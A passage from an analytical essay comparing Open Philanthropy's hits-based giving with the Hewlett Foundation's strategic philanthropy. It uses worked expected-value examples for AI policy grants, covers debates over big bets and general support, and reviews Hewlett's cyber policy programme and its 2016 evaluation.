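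Karnofsky's second reason was comparative advantage, meaning that foundations are freer than governments and investors to support ideas that are unproven, slow to produce results or hard to explain. This is a good reason for philanthropists to fund long shots if anybody does, but it doesn't show that many long shots are worth funding, because other funders may have turned them down for good reasons. He recognised this danger and thought funders should know a subject well enough to tell a neglected idea from a bad one.

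His third reason was the comparison with venture capital, which is helpful up to a point. A funder of policy research may never learn whether a grant worked, while a venture capitalist eventually finds out from a sale or a bankruptcy. Hewlett had to guess its share of the credit in Nigeria, whereas an investor knows exactly what share of a company it owns. And a grant whose effect could be either good or bad can do harm, while an investor can lose only the money it put in.

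Karnofsky objected to requiring strong evidence because he was interested in neglected problems. Good evidence usually takes a lot of time and money to gather, so an idea that already has such evidence has probably found funders. He preferred to estimate a grant's value from its best and worst plausible cases. He used the good a project would do if it achieved its long-term goals as a rough measure of its importance, and the damage it could do if it were misguided to judge how much caution the grant required.

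### One choice under both methods

In this invented example, a foundation has $5 million and proposals from two new AI policy institutes. One, the testing institute, would advise a government that is already drafting rules on how companies must test AI systems. The other, the treaty institute, would design an international agreement on advanced AI that no government has asked for. Success would be worth 1,000 units of benefit for the testing institute and 10,000 for the treaty institute. The foundation would deserve 20% of the credit in either case.

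| | Testing institute | Treaty institute, 5% likelihood | Treaty institute, 2% likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it succeeds | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Likelihood of success | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Foundation's contribution | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 60 units | 100 units | 40 units |
| Expected return per $1 million | 12 units | 20 units | 8 units |

The two grants are worth the same if the treaty institute has a 3% chance of success. The institute is clearly the better grant at 5% and clearly the worse one at 2%, so the decision depends on whether staff can tell a 5% chance from one below 3%.

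A strategic funder would try to get these likelihoods from a theory of change. Suppose the testing institute has to complete three steps. It has a 90% chance of hiring good people, then a two-thirds chance of producing advice that officials can use, and then a 50% chance that they adopt it. Its overall chance is the product, 30%. Suppose the treaty institute has to complete five steps, each with a 55% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. Its overall chance is 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5%. Nobody can reliably tell 55% from 46% for a treaty that does not yet exist, but if the true chance at each step is 46%, the overall chance falls to about 2%.

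A hits-based funder would start from the best case, which is ten times as large for the treaty institute. It would then ask whether the people involved were exceptional and whether anyone else would support them. It might never write down a probability, but choosing the institute would still imply one. A benefit ten times as large justifies the grant only if success is at least a tenth as likely, and a tenth of 30% is 3%, the same threshold as before.

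Doubt about the 5% is not in itself a reason to reject the treaty institute. If staff think that 5% and 2% are equally plausible, they should use the average of 3.5%. The return is then 14 units, which is still higher than the testing institute's. Brest and his co-authors defended rough estimates on similar grounds, arguing that there was no prior reason to expect them to be too high rather than too low.

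That may be true of a single estimate, but a funder that ranks proposals will tend to choose the ones its staff have overestimated. Suppose nine treaty institutes apply, and each has a true 2% chance of success. Staff guess 0.5% for six of them and 5% for the other three, so their guesses are right on average. The foundation funds those three and expects 20 units per $1 million, but the true expected return is 8. Long shots are especially vulnerable because their probabilities are so small. An error of three percentage points turns 5% into 2% and cuts the return by more than half. The same error turns the testing institute's 30% into 27% and cuts its return by a tenth.

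### How many long shots a funder needs

A foundation that funds only one treaty institute will almost certainly fail, so it has to make many grants. If each grant independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus 0.95 raised to the number of grants. That is 14% for three grants, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40. At $5 million each, 40 grants would cost $200 million. The $163.6 million that Hewlett spent on cyber policy would pay for 32 such grants, with an 81% chance of at least one success.

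These results depend on the estimate that each grant has a 5% chance of success. If the chance is really 2%, the foundation could spend $200 million and still have a 45% chance of no successes.

The grants' chances of success may also be linked. Suppose all the institutes rely on a single assumption, such as that major governments will be willing to negotiate about AI in the next decade. Each institute has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. If the assumption has an even chance of being true, each institute still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 50%, however many are funded.

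| Number of $5 million grants | Total cost | 5% each, independent | 2% each, independent | 5% each, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| 20 | $100 million | 64% | 33% | 44% |
| 40 | $200 million | 87% | 55% | 49% |

With three grants, the shared assumption makes almost no difference, so a funder that is just starting may not notice it. With 40 grants, it removes most of the protection the funder expected from making so many. The expected number of successes is still two, because four grants succeed on average if the assumption holds and none do if it fails. A funder who cares only about the expected number would not mind, but a second successful treaty institute probably adds less than the first, so most funders should prefer independent bets.

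Grantees who share a funder and an outlook are likely to share assumptions. They may read the same research, worry about the same dangers and expect the same politicians to listen. If the funder chose them because their views made sense to its staff, a mistake in those views will affect all of them. They will also lose funding together if the funder changes its priorities, and lose credibility together if it becomes unpopular. Open Philanthropy supported people who disagreed about AI risks and remedies, which should have reduced the risk of shared mistakes but could not reduce the financial and reputational risks of having the same funder.

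Hewlett's formula has a similar weakness. The foundation's performing arts staff pointed out that such estimates generally treat the benefits of different activities as independent. A programme that ranks grants one at a time can miss that some grants will fail together and that others are valuable only in combination.

### What the historical hits can show

Karnofsky's historical argument matters because it is the only one of the three that might show how often long shots succeed. His three cases illustrate how large a grant's effects can be, good or bad.

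Karnofsky cited a claim that the Green Revolution saved more than a billion people from starvation. The Green Revolution is the largest of the three successes, but it is weak evidence for hits-based giving in particular, because a strategic funder could have approved it just as readily. Brest also counted it as a success of outcome-oriented giving. In HistPhil's *Nonprofit Sector Research Handbook Forum* (2020), he recalled that Rockefeller's earlier campaigns against hookworm and other diseases had estimated how many people were infected, treated them and then prevented reinfection. He regarded these plans as theories of change, although they weren't called that.

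The contraceptive pill fits Karnofsky's argument better. According to the biographer Jonathan Eig, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick, advised by the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, was the only funder of crucial early research. Karnofsky thinks governments and other funders neglected the subject because it was so controversial. McCormick's support made a great difference, but clinical trials can show whether a drug works, and there is no comparable test for a policy institute.

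The American conservative legal movement is the closest of the three to building a policy field. The political scientist Steve Teles argued that conservative donors spent heavily on long-term, high-risk goals without any way to predict success, and that they profoundly changed the legal profession. Bruce Sievers, a former foundation director who opposed measuring philanthropy by its returns, also cited the rise of conservatism as something measurement would miss. Patient funding can therefore change how a profession thinks, but it also matters whether the change is good, and Americans disagree sharply about this one.

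All three cases are famous because they succeeded, and failed long shots are seldom written about. To estimate how often such grants succeed, a funder would need to know how many comparable ones were made. If donors made 60 similar grants and only these three succeeded, the success rate was 5%, and the treaty institute in the invented example would be the better grant. If they made 150, the rate was 2%, and the testing institute would be better. A funder can't tell which rate is right from the three successes alone. Karnofsky's claim was more modest, that at least a few hits had been large enough to make up for many failures. That is plausible, but a funder needs to know roughly how many failures there will be.

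A comparison by Teles and Mark Schmitt, which Brest discusses, suggests what the success stories leave out. Supporters of health care reform in the United States spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and publicity, and won the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of a cap on greenhouse gas emissions also worked for more than a decade, united well-funded environmental groups behind one plan and won the support of large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. A historian who studied only the health care campaign might conclude that long preparation and broad coalitions produce new laws. Two cases can't give a success rate either, but they show that similar methods can have opposite results.

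Foundations could supply better evidence by publishing their failures in full. Hewlett has sometimes done so. For example, it tried to move 10% of individual Americans' donations from less effective charities to highly effective ones. When independent research and an outside evaluation found no progress, it closed the programme and explained why in a public video. A fair test of hits-based giving would need that kind of account for every grant a funder made over a long period.

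### Which guesses to act on

Strategic funders also support projects that are very unlikely to succeed. At a conference in 2014, James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex, criticised Hewlett and other foundations for supporting the failed climate campaigns. He found it shocking that they had spent half a billion dollars on efforts with "at best a 5-10 percent chance of success". Brest agreed that the chance had been very low but thought Wilsdon had overlooked the size of the possible benefit, an answer Karnofsky could also have given.

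The two methods use the same arithmetic but differ over which guesses a funder should act on. Hewlett's planners wanted each guess written down so that others could challenge it. In the Western plan, outside experts corrected the figures, and the board, other funders and major grantees then reviewed the strategy. Karnofsky questioned his staff closely but did not expect them to explain all their reasons. He worried that staff who had to justify every grant in public would avoid the ones that were hardest to explain, and he thought some of the best grants would be among them.

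A funder that demands a defensible number may reject a good idea simply because it is new, while one that trusts its staff's conviction has less protection against the kind of overestimate that made 2% look like 5%. The treaty institute would probably struggle to get money from the first funder and might get it too easily from the second.

A funder can also check written estimates later. If Hewlett's staff had given many projects a 25% chance of success, about a quarter should have succeeded. But the Hewlett Foundation (2014) acknowledged that evaluation under its older method was "loosely defined and inconsistently employed until 2012", so for years it had no reliable way to check. A hits-based funder could get the same benefit by recording a probability for each grant, even if it can't defend the number.

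A funder would need patience to learn its success rate from its own record. The probability of twenty failures in a row is 36% if each grant has a 5% chance of success, and 67% if each has a 2% chance. After twenty failures, which might take a decade to accumulate, the funder still could not be confident which rate was right.

To rely less on such estimates, Teles and Schmitt suggested that funders should spend less effort evaluating particular campaigns and more evaluating the organisations that run them, looking for people who notice political changes early and adapt to them. An institute's staff have to show that ability repeatedly, so a funder can learn about it long before any treaty succeeds or fails.

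## Choosing whom to fund, how much and on what terms

A funder that judges organisations rather than campaigns still has to work out which organisations are good. Open Philanthropy looked for an exceptional person and trusted that person's judgement, while Hewlett looked for an organisation that shared its goals and had the means to pursue them. They differed less on grant size in practice than their arguments suggest, and neither liked telling a good grantee how to spend the money.

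### Backing a person

A few people giving away a large fortune can't study every grant in detail, so they have to delegate. Karnofsky's *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) describes three ways to do so. A programme officer can examine a project until personally convinced of it. The officer can choose the people and leave the details to them. Or the officer can design a process, such as a set of criteria, and fund whatever meets it. Karnofsky thought processes were a poor way to find hits unless experts designed them for that purpose. He wrote that he and Tuna wanted to find people who would make the decisions the two of them would make with more time and expertise. Open Philanthropy's staff also examined projects, largely to learn over time whose judgement they could trust.

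They delegated inside the organisation as well. Karnofsky hoped the person who knew each cause best, such as Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare, would largely determine its grants. He and Tuna would question a programme officer less as their trust in that officer grew. Delegation was also practical. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy's main goal for 2016 was to give more money, and its team grew little that year.

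Karnofsky described the ideal grant as one that goes to someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. It should sound surprising or even unattractive to him at first, but the programme officer should already have thought hard about how it might fail. Karnofsky would rather support a strong leader's plan than pay an unremarkable organisation to carry out his own.

Karnofsky also hesitated to fund work that looked like a natural fit for another funder. Others might have rejected it for good reasons, or they might have funded it later anyway, so that Open Philanthropy's money would only make it start a little sooner. This concern excluded little in AI governance in 2015, when few other funders were interested. It matters more in a popular field, where a funder has to keep looking for good work that the newcomers will ignore.

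More unusually, Karnofsky let friends advise him and seek grants, because he feared that barring them would mean missing a hit. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Karnofsky lived with people who shared these interests and whose advice he valued. Staff had to disclose relevant relationships to the decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. After these steps, he was still willing to make a grant that his friends strongly supported and outsiders found uninteresting.

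This is a reasonable argument if the friends' ideas are better than other people's, but friendship makes that hard to judge. Someone who has known a researcher for years has better information than an application form can provide, but also more reason to overlook faults. In a small field the problem is almost unavoidable. The experts Hewlett interviewed in 2014 kept naming the same few people, so a funder that refused advice from anyone with a connection to an applicant would have had almost no one to ask. The greater danger is that a funder will miss exceptional leaders because nobody on its staff knows them.

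### Checking an organisation

Hewlett's method put less weight on the individual. According to the Hewlett Foundation's 2012 guide, the capacity scan assessed six things, which included leadership, strategic ability and internal workings. After planning a strategy, staff did fuller due diligence, with visits and conversations, to decide which grantees needed help with their weaknesses.

A brilliant researcher with no organisation would do well on leadership and badly on most other criteria. Open Philanthropy might see an ideal grantee, while Hewlett's staff would have to decide whether to pay for what the researcher lacks or fund someone else. If they chose well, they would avoid a common failure, in which a good idea collapses because nobody can manage the accounts.

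Hewlett also cared about the balance among its grants. Staff seldom put all the money into the activity with the highest expected return, because some activities depend on others and a grantee can use only so much money well. In the conservation programme for the American West, CEA Consulting (2015) counted more than 200 grantees between 2008 and 2014. The safest spending went to land and legal agreements to protect it, and the riskiest went to trying to break a decades-long stalemate over wilderness in Utah.

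Hewlett also funded long shots, but it balanced them with safer grants. A programme with some dependable results can show its board that some grants are working while it waits to see whether the long shots succeed, and its staff may find it easier to keep funding them.

Hewlett normally began a strategy with small, short project grants to several organisations and watched how they performed. It then reduced the number and gave the best ones larger, longer and less restricted grants. In *Letter from President Larry Kramer* (2014), Kramer explained that the foundation took this approach because most of its strategies aimed at a policy change that no single organisation could achieve. He took it as a warning if a strategy never reached the later stage, as happened with the foundation's failed programme to steer individual donors towards effective charities. He was also suspicious of a mature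 strategy that had only long-term grantees, since the foundation's staff might have stopped looking for new ideas.

Open Philanthropy tried to decide whether to trust a grantee before making the grant, by getting to know the person and the field, while Hewlett used early grants to find out. Hewlett's approach wastes less money when the funder has misjudged someone, but a new institute that depends on one-year project grants will struggle to hire good people away from secure jobs.

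### Paying for an organisation or for a project

A strategic funder can give general support as well as fund projects that advance its strategy. In the Hewlett Foundation's 2002 annual report, Brest explained why he disagreed with an experienced evaluation officer at another foundation, who had told him that nobody could evaluate the effect of a general support grant. Large American foundations gave 16% of their grant budgets as general support in 1994 and 11% in 2001, while at Hewlett the share was almost half.

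Brest replied to the evaluation officer that a funder can adopt the grantee's mission as its own and judge the grant much as the organisation judges itself. He recommended "negotiated general operating support", in which the funder and the grantee first agree on a plan, the expected outcomes and how the grantee will report progress. The money then goes to the organisation as a whole, and its leaders decide how to carry out the plan. Hewlett had recently done this with a performing arts group. Hewlett's staff doubted the group's business plan, the group revised it, and Hewlett then made a general support grant.

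Brest didn't think general support would always work. A funder that wants to protect wildlife in the Amazon would waste money by giving general support to an environmental group with dozens of other concerns. But where the funder's goals are close to the group's, he thought the funder should presume in favour of negotiated general support and accept that some of the money will go to things it would not have chosen.

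Brest's strongest reason for giving unrestricted money was overhead, such as rent, electricity and accounting. Some foundations won't pay for it, and others cap it at, say, 10%, which is often far below the real cost. Brest estimated that for every dollar of project money, an organisation must find between 25 cents and more than a dollar of unrestricted money elsewhere. At those rates, an institute with $2 million in project grants needs at least another $500,000, and perhaps more than $2 million, from other sources.

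A new policy institute usually lacks the tuition fees and alumni donations that help support an old university, and in a field with only one large foundation it may have no other funder to rely on. In cyber policy in 2014 or AI governance in 2015, a funder that paid only for projects would have been helping to create institutes that could not cover their operating costs.

General support has two other advantages in policy work. An institute with unrestricted money can respond to a crisis or a new bill without writing another proposal. American law also lets charities use general support for a limited amount of lobbying, but forbids private foundations from earmarking grants for it.

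By 2014, according to Kramer, Hewlett's grantees could freely spend between 65% and 70% of its programme money in a typical year. His figure includes unrestricted grants to a single centre within a larger institution, such as a university. Tax rules class such a grant as project support because the legal recipient is the whole institution, but the centre's director can spend it on whatever the centre needs. Many policy institutes belong to universities, so official figures can understate how freely those institutes can use their money.

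Flexible grants are most useful when they last several years, but multi-year grants are awkward to budget for. Hewlett charges the whole grant to the year in which it is made. Under this rule, a new programme that has $3 million a year and wants to give each grantee $100,000 a year can support 30 organisations immediately with one-year grants. With three-year grants, it can support ten in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 from the third year on. It therefore supports fewer organisations in its first two years, when it knows least about which ones are good and most wants to try several.

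After the 2008 crash shrank its endowment, Hewlett cut its grant budget by 40% over two years. It mostly kept important grantees at the same annual amount but shortened their grants, so many had to reapply every year. In 2014 its board approved $21 million to put perhaps 150 to 200 of these grants back on a three-year cycle.

### How concentrated the money was

In cyber policy, the Hewlett Foundation departed from its usual pattern by beginning with its largest grants, the anchor grants to three universities. It gave think tanks much smaller amounts, around $100,000 to $400,000 a year. The three anchor grants made up about 70% of all the cyber grantmaking Hewlett had approved when consultants studied the programme for their 2018 report.

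Kramer had allowed for generous support from the beginning if a strategy aimed to sustain institutions rather than change a policy. Still, Hewlett committed most of its money before it had seen how any of the three new university programmes performed, which is closer to Karnofsky's approach than to the gradual courtship Kramer described.

When Hewlett renewed the programme in 2017, it moved its think tank money from what it called "spread bets" to larger, longer and more flexible grants for fewer organisations. Informing Change lists the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the resulting anchor think tanks. In 2022 and 2023 Hewlett made four more large grants, of $5 million to $6 million each, to colleges that mainly serve students from minority groups.

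The programme made 344 grants worth $157 million in all, which includes small grants to help grantees run themselves better.

| Hewlett cyber grants, 2014–2023 | Number | Total | Share of money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor universities | 3 | $45 million | 29% | $15 million |
| Minority-serving colleges | 4 | $20–24 million | 13–15% | $5–6 million |
| All other grants | 337 | $88–92 million | 56–59% | $260,000–$275,000 |

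Fewer than 1% of Hewlett's grants accounted for 29% of the money, and seven grants, or 2%, accounted for more than 40%. The other 337 averaged a little over a quarter of a million dollars. That average understates the support for the favoured think tanks, because it includes the small management grants and one organisation could receive several grants. Even so, Hewlett ran two quite different kinds of programme at once, making a few very large commitments to universities and many modest ones to everybody else.

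Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought the large opening grants had discouraged other foundations, which may have concluded that the field didn't need them. They believed more funders would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the beginning. This is speculation, but it fits Hewlett's difficulty in attracting other funders. Other interviewees wished the minority-serving colleges had been funded sooner, since they joined too late to benefit from the meetings and advice that earlier grantees had received.

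In one case, Open Philanthropy concentrated its money even more than Hewlett did. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The commitment was $10 million larger than Hewlett's three anchor grants together. At $11 million a year, it was about two-thirds of Hewlett's average annual spending on its entire cyber programme.

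Open Philanthropy's grant for Georgetown's centre fits the idea of backing a person, since there was no organisation to assess at the time. Hewlett funded the centre later, when it could be judged as an institution. The two methods can therefore work in sequence, with one funder taking the risk of starting an institute and another joining once the institute can be assessed. Hewlett had itself taken the earlier risk with the three university programmes.

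### The argument over big bets

The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that advises wealthy donors, made the case for very large grants, and Hewlett's president later became the best-known critic of them. In *Making Big Bets for Social Change*, Foster, Perreault and colleagues (2016) defined a big bet as a commitment of $10 million or more to an organisation or a defined initiative. They found that only about 20% of the money American donors gave in such gifts between 2000 and 2012 went to social causes such as poverty or the environment. Most of the rest went to universities, hospitals and cultural institutions.

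Their opening example was the Knowledge Is Power Program, or KIPP, a group of publicly funded but independently run charter schools. KIPP had two schools when Don and Doris Fisher, the founders of the clothing company Gap, committed $15 million over three years, which roughly doubled its annual income over that period. KIPP later grew to 183 schools, and its chief executive credited the Fishers with giving it "permission to think big".

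Bridgespan drew its broader evidence from lists of successes. Of the 12 outstanding charities in the book *Forces for Good*, 11 had received a critical big bet, as had more than 70% of 14 successful social movements, including the revival of American conservatism and the Green Revolution. By comparison, 2% of large American human services charities received a big bet between 2000 and 2012.

Foster and colleagues admitted that this did not amount to scientific proof, and the gap is serious. Donors choose carefully, so they tend to give large sums to organisations that are already doing well. The lists also leave out the big bets that failed. Social causes received about 65 of these gifts a year, or some 845 over the 13 years, so looking at a dozen famous charities doesn't show how the other recipients fared.

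Kramer opened his reply, an essay called "Against 'Big Bets'", by complaining that philanthropy had become infatuated with novelty. He argued that most important social problems don't yield to a single large gift, and that smaller grants, made patiently and strategically, are more likely to help. *When are Big Bets the Right Bet?* (2017), Stanford PACS's page for a public debate between Kramer and Foster, quotes his main example, Hewlett's conservation programme in the American West. The programme spent about $20 million a year across many grantees, and no single grant was large enough to attract much notice.

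The average grantee must have received a small share. Even if Hewlett had spent $20 million every year from 2008 to 2014, its 200 or more grantees would have received an average of at most $700,000 each over the seven years. But the whole programme cost far more than $10 million and served one connected set of goals, so it could have counted as a big bet under Bridgespan's definition if Hewlett had announced it as a single initiative with a list of recipients. Foster and colleagues acknowledged that their data would miss such commitments.

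Foster (2017) also accepted that the biggest bets usually follow years of work and several smaller grants, which is close to the sequence Kramer had described at Hewlett. Foster and Kramer therefore agreed that problems need a lot of money over a long time, and disagreed mainly about whether one organisation should receive it.

In 2008 Kramer's own foundation, Hewlett, instead gave a single organisation, the ClimateWorks Foundation, $461 million to start an international campaign against climate change. The grant is second on Bridgespan's list of the largest gifts to social causes. Hewlett gave ClimateWorks another $100 million in 2012. In his 2014 letter Kramer wrote that Hewlett had needed to rethink its climate strategy, chiefly because denial of climate change had unexpectedly returned as a political force after 2008. A funder can't protect itself from that kind of change with a large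 grant to one organisation, or with 200 small grants that all depend on the same politicians.

In a new field, funders are probably limited more by the number of people able to use the money than by the amount of money. The $45 million that Hewlett gave three universities would have paid for about 165 grants of the size it typically made to others. But so few people understood the subject in 2014 that Hewlett could not have found 165 good grantees. It could either give a few universities enough to train more people or wait.

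A large gift can also overwhelm its recipient. Cecilia Conrad, who ran the MacArthur Foundation's competition for a $100 million grant, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a gift should match the size of the challenge, not the grantee's current budget. Yet the competition's first winners, the International Rescue Committee and Sesame Workshop, were both large and experienced, and they had six months and expert help to plan how to absorb the money. Kevin Starr, in an article excerpted by Giving Compass, described a charity leader who felt he would be failing his team unless he took "a wild leap" to win such a gift. Starr admired big bets, partly because most come without restrictions, but suggested spreading them over more time.

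Every large commitment also uses up money that could have gone elsewhere. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Lessons From the Moore Foundation's Largest and Longest Grants* notes that the Moore Foundation accepted this loss for different reasons. It trusted the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) because of its long record, and Conservation International because it had shown it was willing to experiment and change. Hewlett's choice of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT resembles Moore's choice of Caltech. Open Philanthropy relied on Matheny's own record, since the centre had none.

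### Adding what is missing

Kenneth Prewitt, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it is silly for foundations to boast of taking risks. Effective foundations, he argued, remove risk by supplying whatever a project turns out to lack, which also affects how much they give.

His example was the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a foundation that set out in the 1920s to strengthen American social science. It began with research grants and discovered that the country trained too few researchers. It paid for doctoral training, then found that scholars needed contact with European colleagues and with other disciplines, and paid for that too. It helped create missing institutions, including the Social Science Research Council, which supported research across the disciplines. To make the research useful to government, it added support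 for the Brookings Institution and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Other foundations filled further gaps. The Carnegie Corporation created a pension scheme that let professors change universities without losing their retirement benefits, so strong research groups could form.

On this account, research projects and institutions complemented each other. The projects revealed which institutions the field needed, and the institutions then made better projects possible. No single big bet at the beginning would have done the same, because nobody knew about the gaps yet. A foundation that made only small project grants would have found the gaps but been unable to fill them.

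Brest drew a similar lesson from the Green Revolution, crediting Prewitt with the point. Existing organisations sometimes can't or won't do what a funder wants, so the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up new international research centres to develop better crops. A funder that gave only general support to existing organisations would have found none suited to this work.

Hewlett's cyber programme also added new areas of work over time, such as training for the journalists who explain the subject to policymakers and the public. A list of outcomes fixed in 2014 would probably have missed some of these additions.

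Prewitt's example has the same weakness as Karnofsky's historical cases because he, too, chose a success. A foundation can also keep filling gaps in a field that never becomes useful, and each new institution gives the foundation's staff another reason to continue. The example concerns only the risk that a field will fail to develop, not the risk that it will recommend a harmful policy.

### What still separated the two funders

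By the 2020s both funders gave strong institutions money with few restrictions. Hewlett had preferred such grants for decades, and after 2017 it made them to its main cyber think tanks. One grantee told Informing Change that the money had let it hire and train people without immediately having to raise funds for their work. Open Philanthropy had preferred strong leaders and few conditions from the start, and in AI governance that led it to fund a new institution on a scale Hewlett had not attempted for any single cyber grantee.

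In *Four Lessons From $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*, Berger, a co-founder and the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, looks back on more than a decade of what the magazine's introduction calls a "distinct approach" to philanthropy. The approach is distinct mainly in how the organisation chooses its grantees. Its flexible terms are less distinctive, since Brest and Kramer could also have defended them.

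The funders differ in how they treat other donors. Hewlett's 2012 method included a plan for finding partners, and its education staff looked for work they could share with the Gates, Ford, Lumina and Kellogg foundations without duplicating effort. Karnofsky treated another funder's likely interest as a reason to hold back. The organisation has since begun choosing grants for other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, about a fifth of its total.

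This adds another layer of trust. An outside donor trusts Coefficient Giving, whose leaders trust a programme officer, who trusts the head of an institute. Each can know less about the work than the next, which lets a small staff direct more than $1 billion in a year. But if the programme officer has misjudged the head of the institute, nobody above is well placed to notice. Hewlett's agreed plans and reports provide a second source of information, though the grantee writes the reports and Hewlett's staff choose the questions.

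The two approaches would differ most clearly if an institute's founder resigned in the second year of a five-year grant. A funder that had backed the founder would lose its main reason for making the grant and have to decide whether it trusted the successor. A funder that had negotiated a plan with the institute could hold the successor to it, even if the plan no longer made sense.

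## Tracking progress and leaving: Hewlett's ten years in cyber policy

A funder that holds its grantees to a plan needs a way to notice when the plan no longer makes sense. Hewlett's cyber programme shows how one strategic funder tried to do this, from its first plans through two outside evaluations to a scheduled exit.

### Signs instead of targets

Hewlett's staff choose signs of progress, which they call "implementation markers", and check them regularly to see whether a strategy is on course. They also pay outside evaluators to find out why a change is or isn't happening. In its 2019 guide, the foundation asks staff to begin evaluating at least part of every strategy within three years of starting or renewing it. Its benchmark for spending on evaluation is 1.5% to 2% of the grant budget, which would be $2.4 million to $3.1 million for $157 million in cyber grants.

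A marker of progress can be a direction without a number, like the evaluation questions in Hewlett's original cyber plan. Garcia and colleagues told the board in 2014 that Hewlett would have to experiment because the field was so new. They might find that they were having no effect, or more than they expected, or that they had to change course dramatically. They also left the date of Hewlett's exit open, proposing to discuss it with the board as they learned. Any target for the number of well-connected experts would have been a guess, because Hewlett had not yet mapped the experts or the connections between them.

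Hewlett wanted more funders in the field, a goal that even a small increase could satisfy. Robert and Renee Belfer gave Harvard $15 million for a cybersecurity project, and the MassMutual Foundation included $3 million for a cybersecurity institute in a gift to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Inside Philanthropy. Judged only by whether new money was arriving, Hewlett was on course. But each gift went to a single university and did nothing for the think tanks and advocacy groups that relied on Hewlett. The share of each grantee's cyber budget that came from other sources would have been a better measure, and staff could have tracked it from the first year.

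### What the consultants found in 2016

Midway through the first five years, Hewlett hired a strategy consultancy, Camber Collective, to examine its attempt to build a network of experts who could inform policy. Hewlett notes that Upturn, a group with expertise in cyber issues, also contributed. *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), which Hewlett published in 2018, drew on three other pieces of work by Camber. Camber had mapped the field's people and organisations online, studied three policy cases, and looked for lessons in ten other attempts to build fields or networks, from the conservative legal movement to climate change. The policy cases were Chinese commercial espionage, the effort to shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and the US government's decision to give up its oversight of the internet's address system.

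Camber spent more than 40 hours interviewing over 30 people for the evaluation, about half of them Hewlett grantees. It relied heavily on these interviews because the programme was young. Nearly half of the network-building grants were less than a year old, and half had not yet produced a written report. Camber promised confidentiality, although Hewlett's Eli Sugarman had helped draw up an early list of interviewees.

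The map and the case studies confirmed that networks of experts already existed, but the networks were often unconnected with one another, and their members' knowledge often did not reach policymakers. The interviews suggested why. Former officials said that when they needed outside advice, they phoned someone they trusted. One recalled working 20-hour days and reading perhaps a few internal papers. Every former policymaker Camber interviewed seriously doubted that most academic work on cyber policy was useful. This challenged Hewlett's theory of change, in which independent research would improve the debate.

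Interviewees thought more highly of work that brought experts and officials together. Hewlett had paid for Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Stanford, to spend 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications. Mayer believed he was having more influence there than he ever had from outside. In another case, an academic invited an official from the same agency to hear about a university's research and describe the problems she was struggling with. The visit cost about $5,000 and led to new research on questions that officials faced.

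Meetings worked when they were small, repeated and aimed at a practical proposal. Camber's best example was a group at Harvard's Berkman Center that brought together academics, campaigners, company staff, journalists and people from the intelligence agencies for seven or eight hours at a time. It produced "Don't Panic", a report on encryption that attracted press coverage and led to testimony in Congress. Interviewees thought most of the larger conferences produced discussion but little action, and one influential expert went only to the dinners.

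Camber also found that the experts seemed to lean left, which limited their influence in Washington. A well-regarded report on encryption from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), "Keys Under Doormats", had barely reached conservative policymakers. This weakness became more serious when Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2016, just before Camber finished its evaluation.

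### Doubts about the largest grants

Camber's interviewees criticized the grants to Stanford, Berkeley and MIT most. More than half of them, including many academics, doubted that universities would study questions useful to officials, talk to officials about the results, or publish in time to matter. Some were puzzled that Hewlett had put most of its money there. Each of these three grants was at least 30 times what the Berkman Center had spent on its group and on "Don't Panic".

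That comparison favours small grants more than it should, because short grants are designed to produce results early, while a new university centre may take years to train its first graduates. Camber said it was too soon to judge the three universities and attributed some of the criticism to jealousy. It worried less about Hewlett's choice of universities than about whether any institution was ready to spend that much money well.

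Tenure was a problem whichever grantees Hewlett chose. A respected expert at one of the anchor universities told Camber that he would never advise a student to follow his path. His work crossed disciplines, reached policymakers and was in most ways what Hewlett wanted, but he could not get tenure because no department had a place for it. A foundation can pay for a centre, but as long as departments control permanent jobs, the people trained there may have to leave either the subject or the university.

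More broadly, Camber asked how long Hewlett planned to stay. If it meant to leave within two years, it should favour fellowships, small meetings and research on immediate policy questions. If it was willing to wait, it could invest in training a new generation, although Camber expected the generational gap in technical knowledge to take 20 to 30 years to close without help. In the end, Hewlett stayed seven more years, long enough to build degree programmes but not to see most of their graduates reach senior positions.

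### What Hewlett changed

The foundation raised the programme's annual budget in November 2016 and renewed the programme the following year with another $50 million over five years. Several of its decisions matched Camber's advice. Camber had warned that the money outside the anchor grants was spread too thin, and Hewlett concentrated its think tank funding on fewer organisations. Camber had suggested training reporters who did not normally cover cybersecurity, such as those at the White House or on business desks, and Hewlett made explaining the field's work to decision-makers and the public one of its three goals. Camber had also urged Hewlett to look both to the free-market right and abroad, and the new anchor think tanks included the right-leaning R Street Institute and the CyberPeace Institute, which works internationally.

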